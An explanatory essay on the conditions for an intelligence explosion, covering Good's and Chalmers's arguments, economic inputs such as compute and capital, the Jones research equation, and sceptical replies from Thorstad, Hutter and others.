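# Conditions for an intelligence explosion and the role of economic inputs

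## What is an intelligence explosion, and what inputs does it need?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability that would occur if AI systems could build better AI systems, which could then build better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, who turned Good's argument into formal premises in *The Singularity* (2010), adds that if people designed the first such machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something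 better than itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever it designs.

Good names a designer and a design but leaves out the chips, power, data, money and time the designer needs to work. He does consider cost a few paragraphs later, where he prices a simulation of all the neurons in a brain at a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubts that anyone would put up more than a small fraction of that. He also imagines a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment", though he doesn't say who would make the equipment or pay for it. But he never estimates what the second machine or the tenth would cost, or how long each would take, and whether the sequence is explosive or slow depends on those figures.

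### One round of AI development in 2026

To see where the missing inputs come in, it helps to follow one new model from idea to release.

AI development starts with people choosing what to try. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Anthropic says human researchers are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

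AI systems now do much of the rest. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Using AI systems as researchers has a running cost, because they need inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. In one project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. They recovered 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The project also still needed a small amount of human labour, because people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

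Ideas then need testing, which takes experimental compute. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the final training run, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. This can be the largest use of chips in the process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% went to experiments.

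The final run uses training compute, data and time. The data include filtered text and practice tasks, on which the model learns by trial and error after its basic training. The research group Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

Once training ends, the company runs the model for paying customers and for its own researchers, who use it to build the next model, completing the feedback loop. This internal use is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

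All of this requires capital. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But money can't immediately provide capacity that hasn't been built yet. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, power grid expansion and the bandwidth between chips as things that could slow AI progress.

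A better model directly improves only one input to the next round of AI improvement, cognitive labour (the thinking work that goes into research). The supply of chips, power and money grows only if something else increases it. In Good's argument, by contrast, the next round needs only a better machine.

### The economists' vocabulary

Economists have a set of concepts for problems like this, and most of the later arguments depend on them.

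A **feedback loop** exists when a system's output later becomes its input. For example, a model might make its developers 10% more productive, and they might use the extra work to build a successor that makes them 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies have such loops, and that AI has had them for a long time. Finding a loop therefore proves very little unless we also know how strong it is.

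A **stock** is an amount that exists at a moment, and a **flow** is what gets added to it over a period. A company that owns 100,000 chips and buys 20,000 a year has a stock of 100,000 and a flow of 20,000 a year. In software, the stock is algorithmic efficiency, or *A*, which is how much a given amount of compute achieves thanks to better software. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700, so *A* grew 700-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. An explosion driven by software requires the flow of new improvements to rise fast enough as the stock rises.

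A **production function** is a rule that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. For example, if research output equals the square root of the product of researchers and chips, then 100 researchers with 400 chips produce 200 units. Cunningham and colleagues build their basic account of AI progress from two such functions. The first turns human labour and AI capability into better algorithms, and the second turns better algorithms and training compute into AI capability, so the output of each is an input to the other.

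**Elasticity** is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. In the square-root example, 1% more researchers with the same chips yields about 0.5% more research, so the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.8%, then 1% better algorithms speed up research by 0.4%.

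Inputs are **complements** when each is of little use without the other. If every experiment needs one researcher and ten chips, a lab with 100 researchers and 1,000 chips can run 100 experiments at once. If it adds 900 AI researchers but no chips, it can still run only 100. Inputs are **substitutes** when one can replace the other. If an AI agent can do whatever a human programmer does, 100 programmers and 900 agents do the work of 1,000 programmers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output. When it is above 1, they are substitutes. Much of the disagreement about intelligence explosions is about whether σ between cognitive labor and experimental compute is above or below 1.

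**Diminishing returns** set in when each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, the next takes 200 and the one after that takes 400. A fixed team of 100 then needs one year, two years and four years. But if AI does the research, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, the workforce grows as fast as the difficulty and every doubling takes one year. Whether progress slows, stays steady or accelerates therefore depends on how steeply returns diminish.

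### Four patterns of growth

People often call any fast growth "exponential", which hides important differences. The table shows four quantities over five years, each starting at 1.

| Year | Linear: add 1 each year | Exponential: double each year | Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 3, then 4... | Singular: 5 divided by the years left until year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
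| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date, which in this example is the end of year five. The singular curve stays at or below the straight line for the first four years, yet two days before the end of year five it is above 900. A process can therefore look unremarkable for most of its history and still be singular.

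In the faster-than-exponential column, growth speeds up forever but capability stays finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that economists' models tend to miss this case because they start from an equation in which the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some fixed power. Under that equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but this isn't true of all equations. For example, if a measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity.

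A claim that AI capability is growing exponentially also means little without a stated scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, as Ord notes.

### Automation, acceleration and infinity

Writers on this subject often use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, so they can seem to disagree even when they agree on the facts. Anthropic uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says hasn't happened yet. Ord uses it for any case where AI contributes to AI research, even if people do almost all the work, and in that sense it's well under way.

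Cunningham and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* only for capability going to infinity in finite time, and define narrower terms for other cases. *R&D automatability* means that AI, on its own, can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might still keep its human researchers because of regulation or because it is slow to change, so automatability doesn't guarantee automation. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems alone can speed up AI progress, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

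That last definition is much stricter than Good's. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote of an "explosive" development in science and explained in a note that he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Chalmers likewise counts Good's process as an intelligence explosion whether or not anything goes to infinity. This broader sense seems more useful, and the stricter one can be called "singular growth".

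Automating research doesn't necessarily make it accelerate, though Good assumed roughly that it does when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but each doubling also takes four times as much work as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four, so progress slows down even though research is fully automated.

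The test for acceleration in Cunningham and colleagues is about elasticities. Hold the outside inputs fixed, raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%, and see how much the flow of new improvements rises. There are two routes to add up. Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AI more capable, which speeds up the search:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

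To illustrate with invented numbers, a direct effect of 0.5 plus the earlier chain of 0.5 × 0.8 gives a total of 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, the flow of improvements then rises by a factor of only 1.87, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 7% and progress gradually fizzles out. If the effect of AI on research is 1.2 instead of 0.8, the total becomes 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 7% with every doubling. This test does not require AI to have replaced all human researchers, so acceleration could begin before full automation.

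Acceleration doesn't have to last either. The elasticities can change as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at, and then the other parts limit progress. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, if the code that runs a model's calculations already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

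Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will actually become infinite. The claim is usually that a singular curve could fit some stretch of AI progress better than an exponential would, before some limit takes over. An infinite measurement also isn't always dramatic. For example, a system's average time between mistakes on a kind of task becomes infinite when it stops making them, which only means that its accuracy has reached 100%.

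Milder cases could still be dangerous. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve. Progress would not become self-accelerating or reach infinity, but each year would bring as much of it as a decade at the human pace.

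## What conditions did Chalmers set?

Chalmers listed what has to be true for an intelligence explosion to follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good had not done. With the premises listed, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which one they reject.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers's argument defines three levels of ability. AI is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

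Chalmers qualifies each of these claims with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build the next system could be a defeater.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the step to AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because of a selection effect. Even if evolution almost never produces intelligence, anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did.

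The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI, because some methods are easier to improve than others. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is different because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers calls methods like this "extendible", and argues that AI will come from either an extendible method or one that soon leads to an extendible method.

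The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument rewritten as a mathematical induction, which shows that every case holds by showing that the first holds and that each case leads to the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers claims that, absent defeaters, each system will create another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself. Enough steps of size δ then add up to superintelligence. Chalmers makes δ a ratio, such as 1.1, and defines AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, to answer the objection that fixed steps might never add up to the gap between AI+ and AI++.

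Chalmers argues that each system can make the next step because of the **proportionality thesis**, which Good took for granted. The thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

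A system far less intelligent than people could start the line, provided it could improve itself or design a better one. Chalmers thought it wasn't obvious that any such system would exist, and treated a start at the human level as the clearest case.

### The argument without intelligence

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, and others doubt that a measure made for people would work for machines. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of his argument that needs only cognitive capacities we can compare between systems, such as programming ability. In this version, G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science.

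The definitions are as follows:

- A *parameter* assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. It measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of that capacity.
- G′ (read "G prime") measures what a system can create. G′(x) is the highest value of G that x could give to something it builds. If the best programming system a lab could build would score 110, the lab's G′ is 110.
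- G *strictly tracks* H if a lead in G always brings at least a proportionate lead in H. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G *loosely tracks* H if a large enough G guarantees any level of H. For every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that all systems above x on G are above y on H. It might take a thousandfold rise in G to double H.
- A system is *downstream* from x if it comes from a chain of creations that starts with x, with G rising at every link.
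- G is *self-amplifying* relative to x if x can create something with more G than it has itself, so that G′(x) > G(x), and if G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x.

The strict tracking of G′ by G is the proportionality thesis again, with "intelligence" taken out.

The argument now needs the premises that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. If both hold, then, absent defeaters, there will be systems with far more G and H than humans have.

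To see how the proof works, suppose people score 100 on G and the best machine they can build would score 110.

1. Call people AI₀. By the self-amplification premise, G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), so people can create a system, AI₁, with more G than they have. Here it scores 110.
2. Let δ = G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Here it is 1.1.
3. G strictly tracks G′, so AI₁'s lead in G carries over to what it can create: G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
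4. People were able to create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). It follows that G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), which here is 1.1 × 110 = 121.
5. AI₁ can therefore create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).
6. Because δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually passes any number. Absent defeaters, G therefore rises past any level.
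7. Now pick any level of H. By the correlation premise, some level of G guarantees it, and by line 6 some system in the line reaches that level of G. So H rises past any level too.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to attack a premise or point to a defeater. Line 3 is the most open to challenge. It compares the first machine with people, so strict tracking has to hold for the change from human designers to machine designers, and also from each machine to the next. A machine that writes code 10% better than people do might be much worse at choosing experiments, and then its lead in programming wouldn't carry over to what it can create.

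### Weaker premises, and two examples

Chalmers points out that weaker conditions are enough for the argument. For example, the tracking can fail in most systems as long as it holds within one type, such as a particular family of architectures, whose members can create further members. So a critic can't refute him by showing that some AI designs stop yielding improvements.

G can also track H′, the ability to create systems with H, instead of H itself. For example, being a better designer probably doesn't make a system happier, but it might make the system better at creating happy ones. Happiness could then explode along with design ability, perhaps in offshoots from the main line, if the designers chose to create happy systems.

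G and H can also amplify each other even when neither would amplify itself. Suppose that building better AI requires both programming skill to write the code and good judgement to choose the experiments. A system with a lot of both could create a successor with more of both. This seems closer than the single-capacity version to how Anthropic divides its work between AI coders and human researchers.

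Finally, the amplification does not have to continue forever. If "far beyond human" means 100 times the human level of G, the line needs only log_δ 100 generations, the number of times 1 must be multiplied by δ to reach 100. With a gain of 10% per generation, that is log 100 / log 1.1 = 48.3, so 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a capacity people care about, H, that rises a hundredfold only after G has risen a thousandfold. At 10% per generation that takes 73 generations, so H would reach its target 24 generations after G reached its own.

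Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplied together (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ...), these gains never bring the total above about 1.21 times the starting level.

| Generations | G if every gain is 10% | G if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
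| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |
| 73 | 1,051 | 1.21 |

The two lines are identical after one generation, so we can't tell from a first success which one we're on. There are also cases in between. If the gains are 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on, G eventually passes every level, but a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion generations.

The proof also puts no limit on how long a generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each, or 98 years at two years each. Chalmers gets "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

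### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers summarises his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and he sorts the obstacles according to which part they would remove.

Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. People might be close to the upper limit of intelligence, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. More intelligent systems might be possible but beyond our ability to build. Or designers who improve a system by small steps might get stuck at a point where every small change makes it worse. He replies that designers can also use "hill-leaping", spotting a promising design some distance away and going straight to it.

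Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he answers it only briefly. He expects a 10% increase in ability to bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance, though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. This is weak support for a thesis that has to hold for dozens of generations. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example is a single point from the early days of computing and that it confuses intelligence with design ability. Chalmers's fallback is that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

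If there are correlation obstacles, G could explode without other capacities improving along with it. For example, AI systems might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers calls it an open question how strongly G correlates with other capacities, though he suspects that enough correlations hold to make any explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, arise when a system could create a better one but doesn't. Some are motivational. People might not want to build AI+, or might prevent it, and AI+ systems might decide that creating successors isn't in their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he isn't sure there will be any. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it wouldn't, because doing so would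 make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

The remaining defeaters are situational, and he names two kinds, disasters and resource limitations.

### Where economics enters

Chalmers gives resources only a few sentences. He says most feedback loops in nature peter out because resources such as energy run short. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies will probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems would find new ways to exploit energy. He says something similar about financial and social resources. He gives no figures and doesn't discuss the supply of chips, perhaps because in 2010 he thought software was the biggest bottleneck to AI.

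Suppose AI₅ has complete plans for AI₆, but training AI₆ would take ten times as many chips as exist. The explosion would stop there. Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, because it covers only what happens if there are no defeaters, and the chip shortage is a defeater.

You could also describe this situation as one where AI₅ isn't able to create AI₆. Under that description, G′(AI₅) is lower than the plans suggest, strict tracking fails, and the self-amplification premise is false. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that the line is blurry between circumstances that prevent a system from using a capacity and circumstances that mean it never had the capacity, and that resource limitations could fall on either side. He says this "will not matter much for our purposes".

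G′ has no definite value until someone says what resources the system gets. It is supposed to depend only on the system, but a lab with 10,000 chips and an otherwise identical lab with a million chips can build very different successors. The choice of resources matters a lot. If the purpose is to work out whether an explosion will happen, it is strange to count an ability that the system would have only with chips it lacks.

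The self-amplification premise is easier to believe if resources are unlimited, but no actual lab has unlimited resources. If resources are fixed, the premise is very demanding, because every system has to build a better successor using the same chips, power and money. This version is close to the acceleration test that Cunningham and colleagues use. If resources grow over time, the premise depends on how fast they grow and what they cost, so anyone defending it needs a model of the economy.

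Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Counting resource limits as defeaters brings back some of this problem, since nuclear wars are rare but every AI project has a limited budget. He could reply that scarcity is a defeater only when it actually stops the next system from being built, and that he doesn't expect this for many generations. That position is reasonable, but it is an economic forecast, and his only evidence for it is a brief remark about energy.

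Chalmers's 2012 reply doesn't settle the matter. He lists resource limitations alongside catastrophes as situational defeaters and doesn't return to the footnote. He discusses economic growth as an alternative to the explosion, not as the source of its inputs. In response to the suggestion that ordinary progress would produce superintelligence anyway, he notes that IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+. He thinks economic and cultural development is perhaps more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to produce a gap as large as the one between humans and mice within centuries.

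### What would explode?

The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose people score 10 on G and each generation scores 10% more than the last. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, people score 1 and their successors score 1.041, 1.083 and 1.124. The gains are 4.1%, 4.0% and 3.8%, so strict tracking fails, even though the machines are the same. A hundredfold rise takes 2,392 generations on this scale instead of 49.

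Chalmers answers that we should use only measures that match our intuitions well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to mean. This rules out silly scales but doesn't settle which of two sensible ones to use. Some results still hold when the scale changes. For example, Ord shows that growth that reaches infinity at a finite date also does so on a logarithmic scale.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) takes this further by imagining a world that consists only of chess, where a perfect program has intelligence 1 and the best program at time *t* has intelligence *t*. At time 1 the programs become perfect and nothing dramatic happens. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − intelligence), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score goes to infinity at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because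 a program that scores 0.001 higher on that scale is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

The same thing could happen outside chess. Hutter favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. If people already score 0.5, nothing can be more than twice as intelligent as we are, but if we score 0.001, the scale leaves room for a hundredfold rise. Hutter doubts that we're near the top but says he can't rule it out.

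Hutter agrees with most of what Chalmers says but complains that Chalmers never explains what it would mean for intelligence, rather than speed, to explode. He considers a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If extra compute speeds up the whole world evenly, the inhabitants will notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside will see activity too fast to follow, and eventually something like noise. If the extra compute is used to add inhabitants, each stays as limited as before, although the society as a whole may invent things faster.

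Chalmers replies that an even speed-up is unlikely, so the inhabitants would have slower processes to compare themselves with. He adds that better algorithms would make a visible difference in kind. He agrees that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and thinks speed could be enough for something close to a singularity, since a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond us. I think that's right for the feedback loop, because the next system depends on how much research gets done, and a fast mediocre researcher can do a lot of it.

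Compute matters more to Hutter than to Chalmers. Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion with fixed compute "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and the 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2019 suggests that better algorithms can get much more out of a fixed stock of chips. However, the companies that made those gains also had more and more chips to experiment with. Hutter also points out that factories have to make the new computers, and he expects that intelligent programs would quickly use up whatever resources they had and then compete for more. On this view, scarcity is a normal part of the process, which makes it hard to classify as a defeater.

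Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, argues in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence cannot develop inside a closed system because it depends on rich sensory and physical interaction with the outside world. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

Chalmers answers that people can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. He says this may take more resources, but the argument otherwise still holds. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values could act as a resource limitation and slow the explosion. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason is that values need a rich environment, and that an AI could have one.

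This seems like a good answer to the claim that AI can't be intelligent, but a weaker one to the claim that an intelligence explosion can't happen. If each new system has to learn from the physical world, each generation needs robots, laboratories and time, which better thinking alone doesn't supply. Conceding "more resources" therefore matters much more to how fast AI can improve than to whether it is possible.

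### The thesis that nobody discussed

Of the 26 commentaries on the 2010 paper, AI researcher Drew McDermott's came closest to addressing the proportionality thesis. McDermott argued that a series of smaller and smaller increases, such as 10%, 5%, 2.5%, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series because every increase must be at least δ. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real systems can keep improving by that much. Chalmers accepts that this question is open, and writes that it was "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on it, since the success of his argument may depend largely on the answer.

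He also passes on a parody he heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

Chalmers suggests some reasons why the parody fails. We may not know how to train a superteacher in the first place, and a teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain might also make diminishing returns inevitable. AI designers can avoid that last problem because they can redesign the system itself as well as improve its training. But they could still face diminishing returns for other reasons, with each improvement harder to make than the one before.

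## Does each improvement make the next one too hard?

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad uses figures like these to argue that believers in an intelligence explosion assume much more growth than their evidence supports.

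He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The fish that bite easily are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't solve this, because the AI has to work on the same remaining problems.

Thorstad also distrusts forecasts that extend a curve. World population grew very quickly for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. He thinks the prediction that intelligence will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs many good reasons, but Chalmers offers little more than the example of Turing.

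In the model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the speed at which a machine's intelligence rises equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In one version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. This requires recalcitrance to fall as the machine improves. To support that assumption, Bostrom supposes that computers have doubled in capacity about every 18 months under roughly constant effort.

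Thorstad answers that the effort wasn't constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose 18-fold. Bostrom also gives five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low, and Thorstad finds three of them plausible but too weak. For example, Bostrom suggests that an AI could improve by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. He regards the other two reasons as hopes that Bostrom gives no evidence for, including the suggestion that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence.

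In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already identified the central issue in this dispute as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better at thinking a system becomes when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He looked for evidence in human evolution, chess programs and the history of chips. Later writers have mostly used an equation from economics, which separates two reasons why research might slow down.

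### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which for AI software means algorithmic efficiency. Ȧ (read "A dot") is how much *A* rises per year, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies progress by only about 1.52 (2^0.6), because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

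The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To see this, divide both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, past progress doesn't affect the growth rate. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies a fixed-size team's rate of progress by 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71, a slowdown of about 29%.

If β is above zero, a team of fixed size makes slower and slower percentage progress. Technology has kept growing anyway. Ord recounts Jones's explanation that better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers. AI could make the same loop much faster, because running another copy of a model takes much less time than raising and educating a person.

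### When the researchers are AI systems

Suppose that AI does all the research. If each copy needs a certain amount of compute, then doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many copies. The number of researchers is therefore proportional to compute, *C*, times efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into the Jones equation gives

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate:

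Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, only the last term can change. As *A* rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Writers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. With fixed compute, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

This is the elasticity test from Cunningham and colleagues with specific values. The direct effect of existing algorithms on new ones is 1 − β, and the effect through AI researchers is λ. Their sum is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

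The ratio r is also the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of the workforce when the growth rate is steady. An AI workforce on fixed chips grows in proportion to *A*. If r is 1.2, keeping growth steady requires the workforce to double by the time *A* has risen 2.3-fold. The AI workforce has also risen 2.3-fold by then, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, the workforce has to double by the time *A* has risen 1.74-fold, but it has risen only 1.74-fold, so growth slows.

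Suppose λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1 = 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. These shrinking intervals sum to 0.5 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 7.5 years, when *A* becomes infinite in the model. If β = 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.15) = 0.90. Each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and *A* never becomes infinite.

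| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after each doubling | 7% higher | 10% lower |
| Years for the first ten doublings | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Years for the next ten doublings | 1.9 | 23.6 |
| Years for the first ten doublings with a fixed human team | 37 | 132 |

Ten doublings is about a thousandfold improvement. In both columns, ideas get harder to find at every step, and a human team of fixed size slows down badly. With AI researchers, progress accelerates anyway in the first column. It doesn't in the second, but a thousandfold improvement still takes 8.3 years instead of 132. An r below 1 would therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but not very large gains.

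Papers define *r* differently. Here it always means λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent on *A*, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the first column and 0.85 in the second. Both measures equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ otherwise.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways software can improve. It can reduce the compute needed to run an AI of a given ability, which directly allows more copies, or reduce the compute needed to train a more capable AI, which gives better researchers instead of more of them. The equation L = C × A treats the second kind of gain as if it were the first, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It might even be too cautious, because a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

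### What is left of the sceptical argument

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but that only means β is above zero, not that it is larger than λ.

His own example of computer chips shows that a field can have severe diminishing returns and still be far above the threshold. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 21.5 times, which is roughly a three-million-fold improvement. The research effort behind it rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. If the number of chip researchers had grown in proportion to chip capacity, the industry would have had three million times as many researchers for work that needed only 18 times as many. No such explosion happened, because chips didn't do the research and chip factories take years to build.

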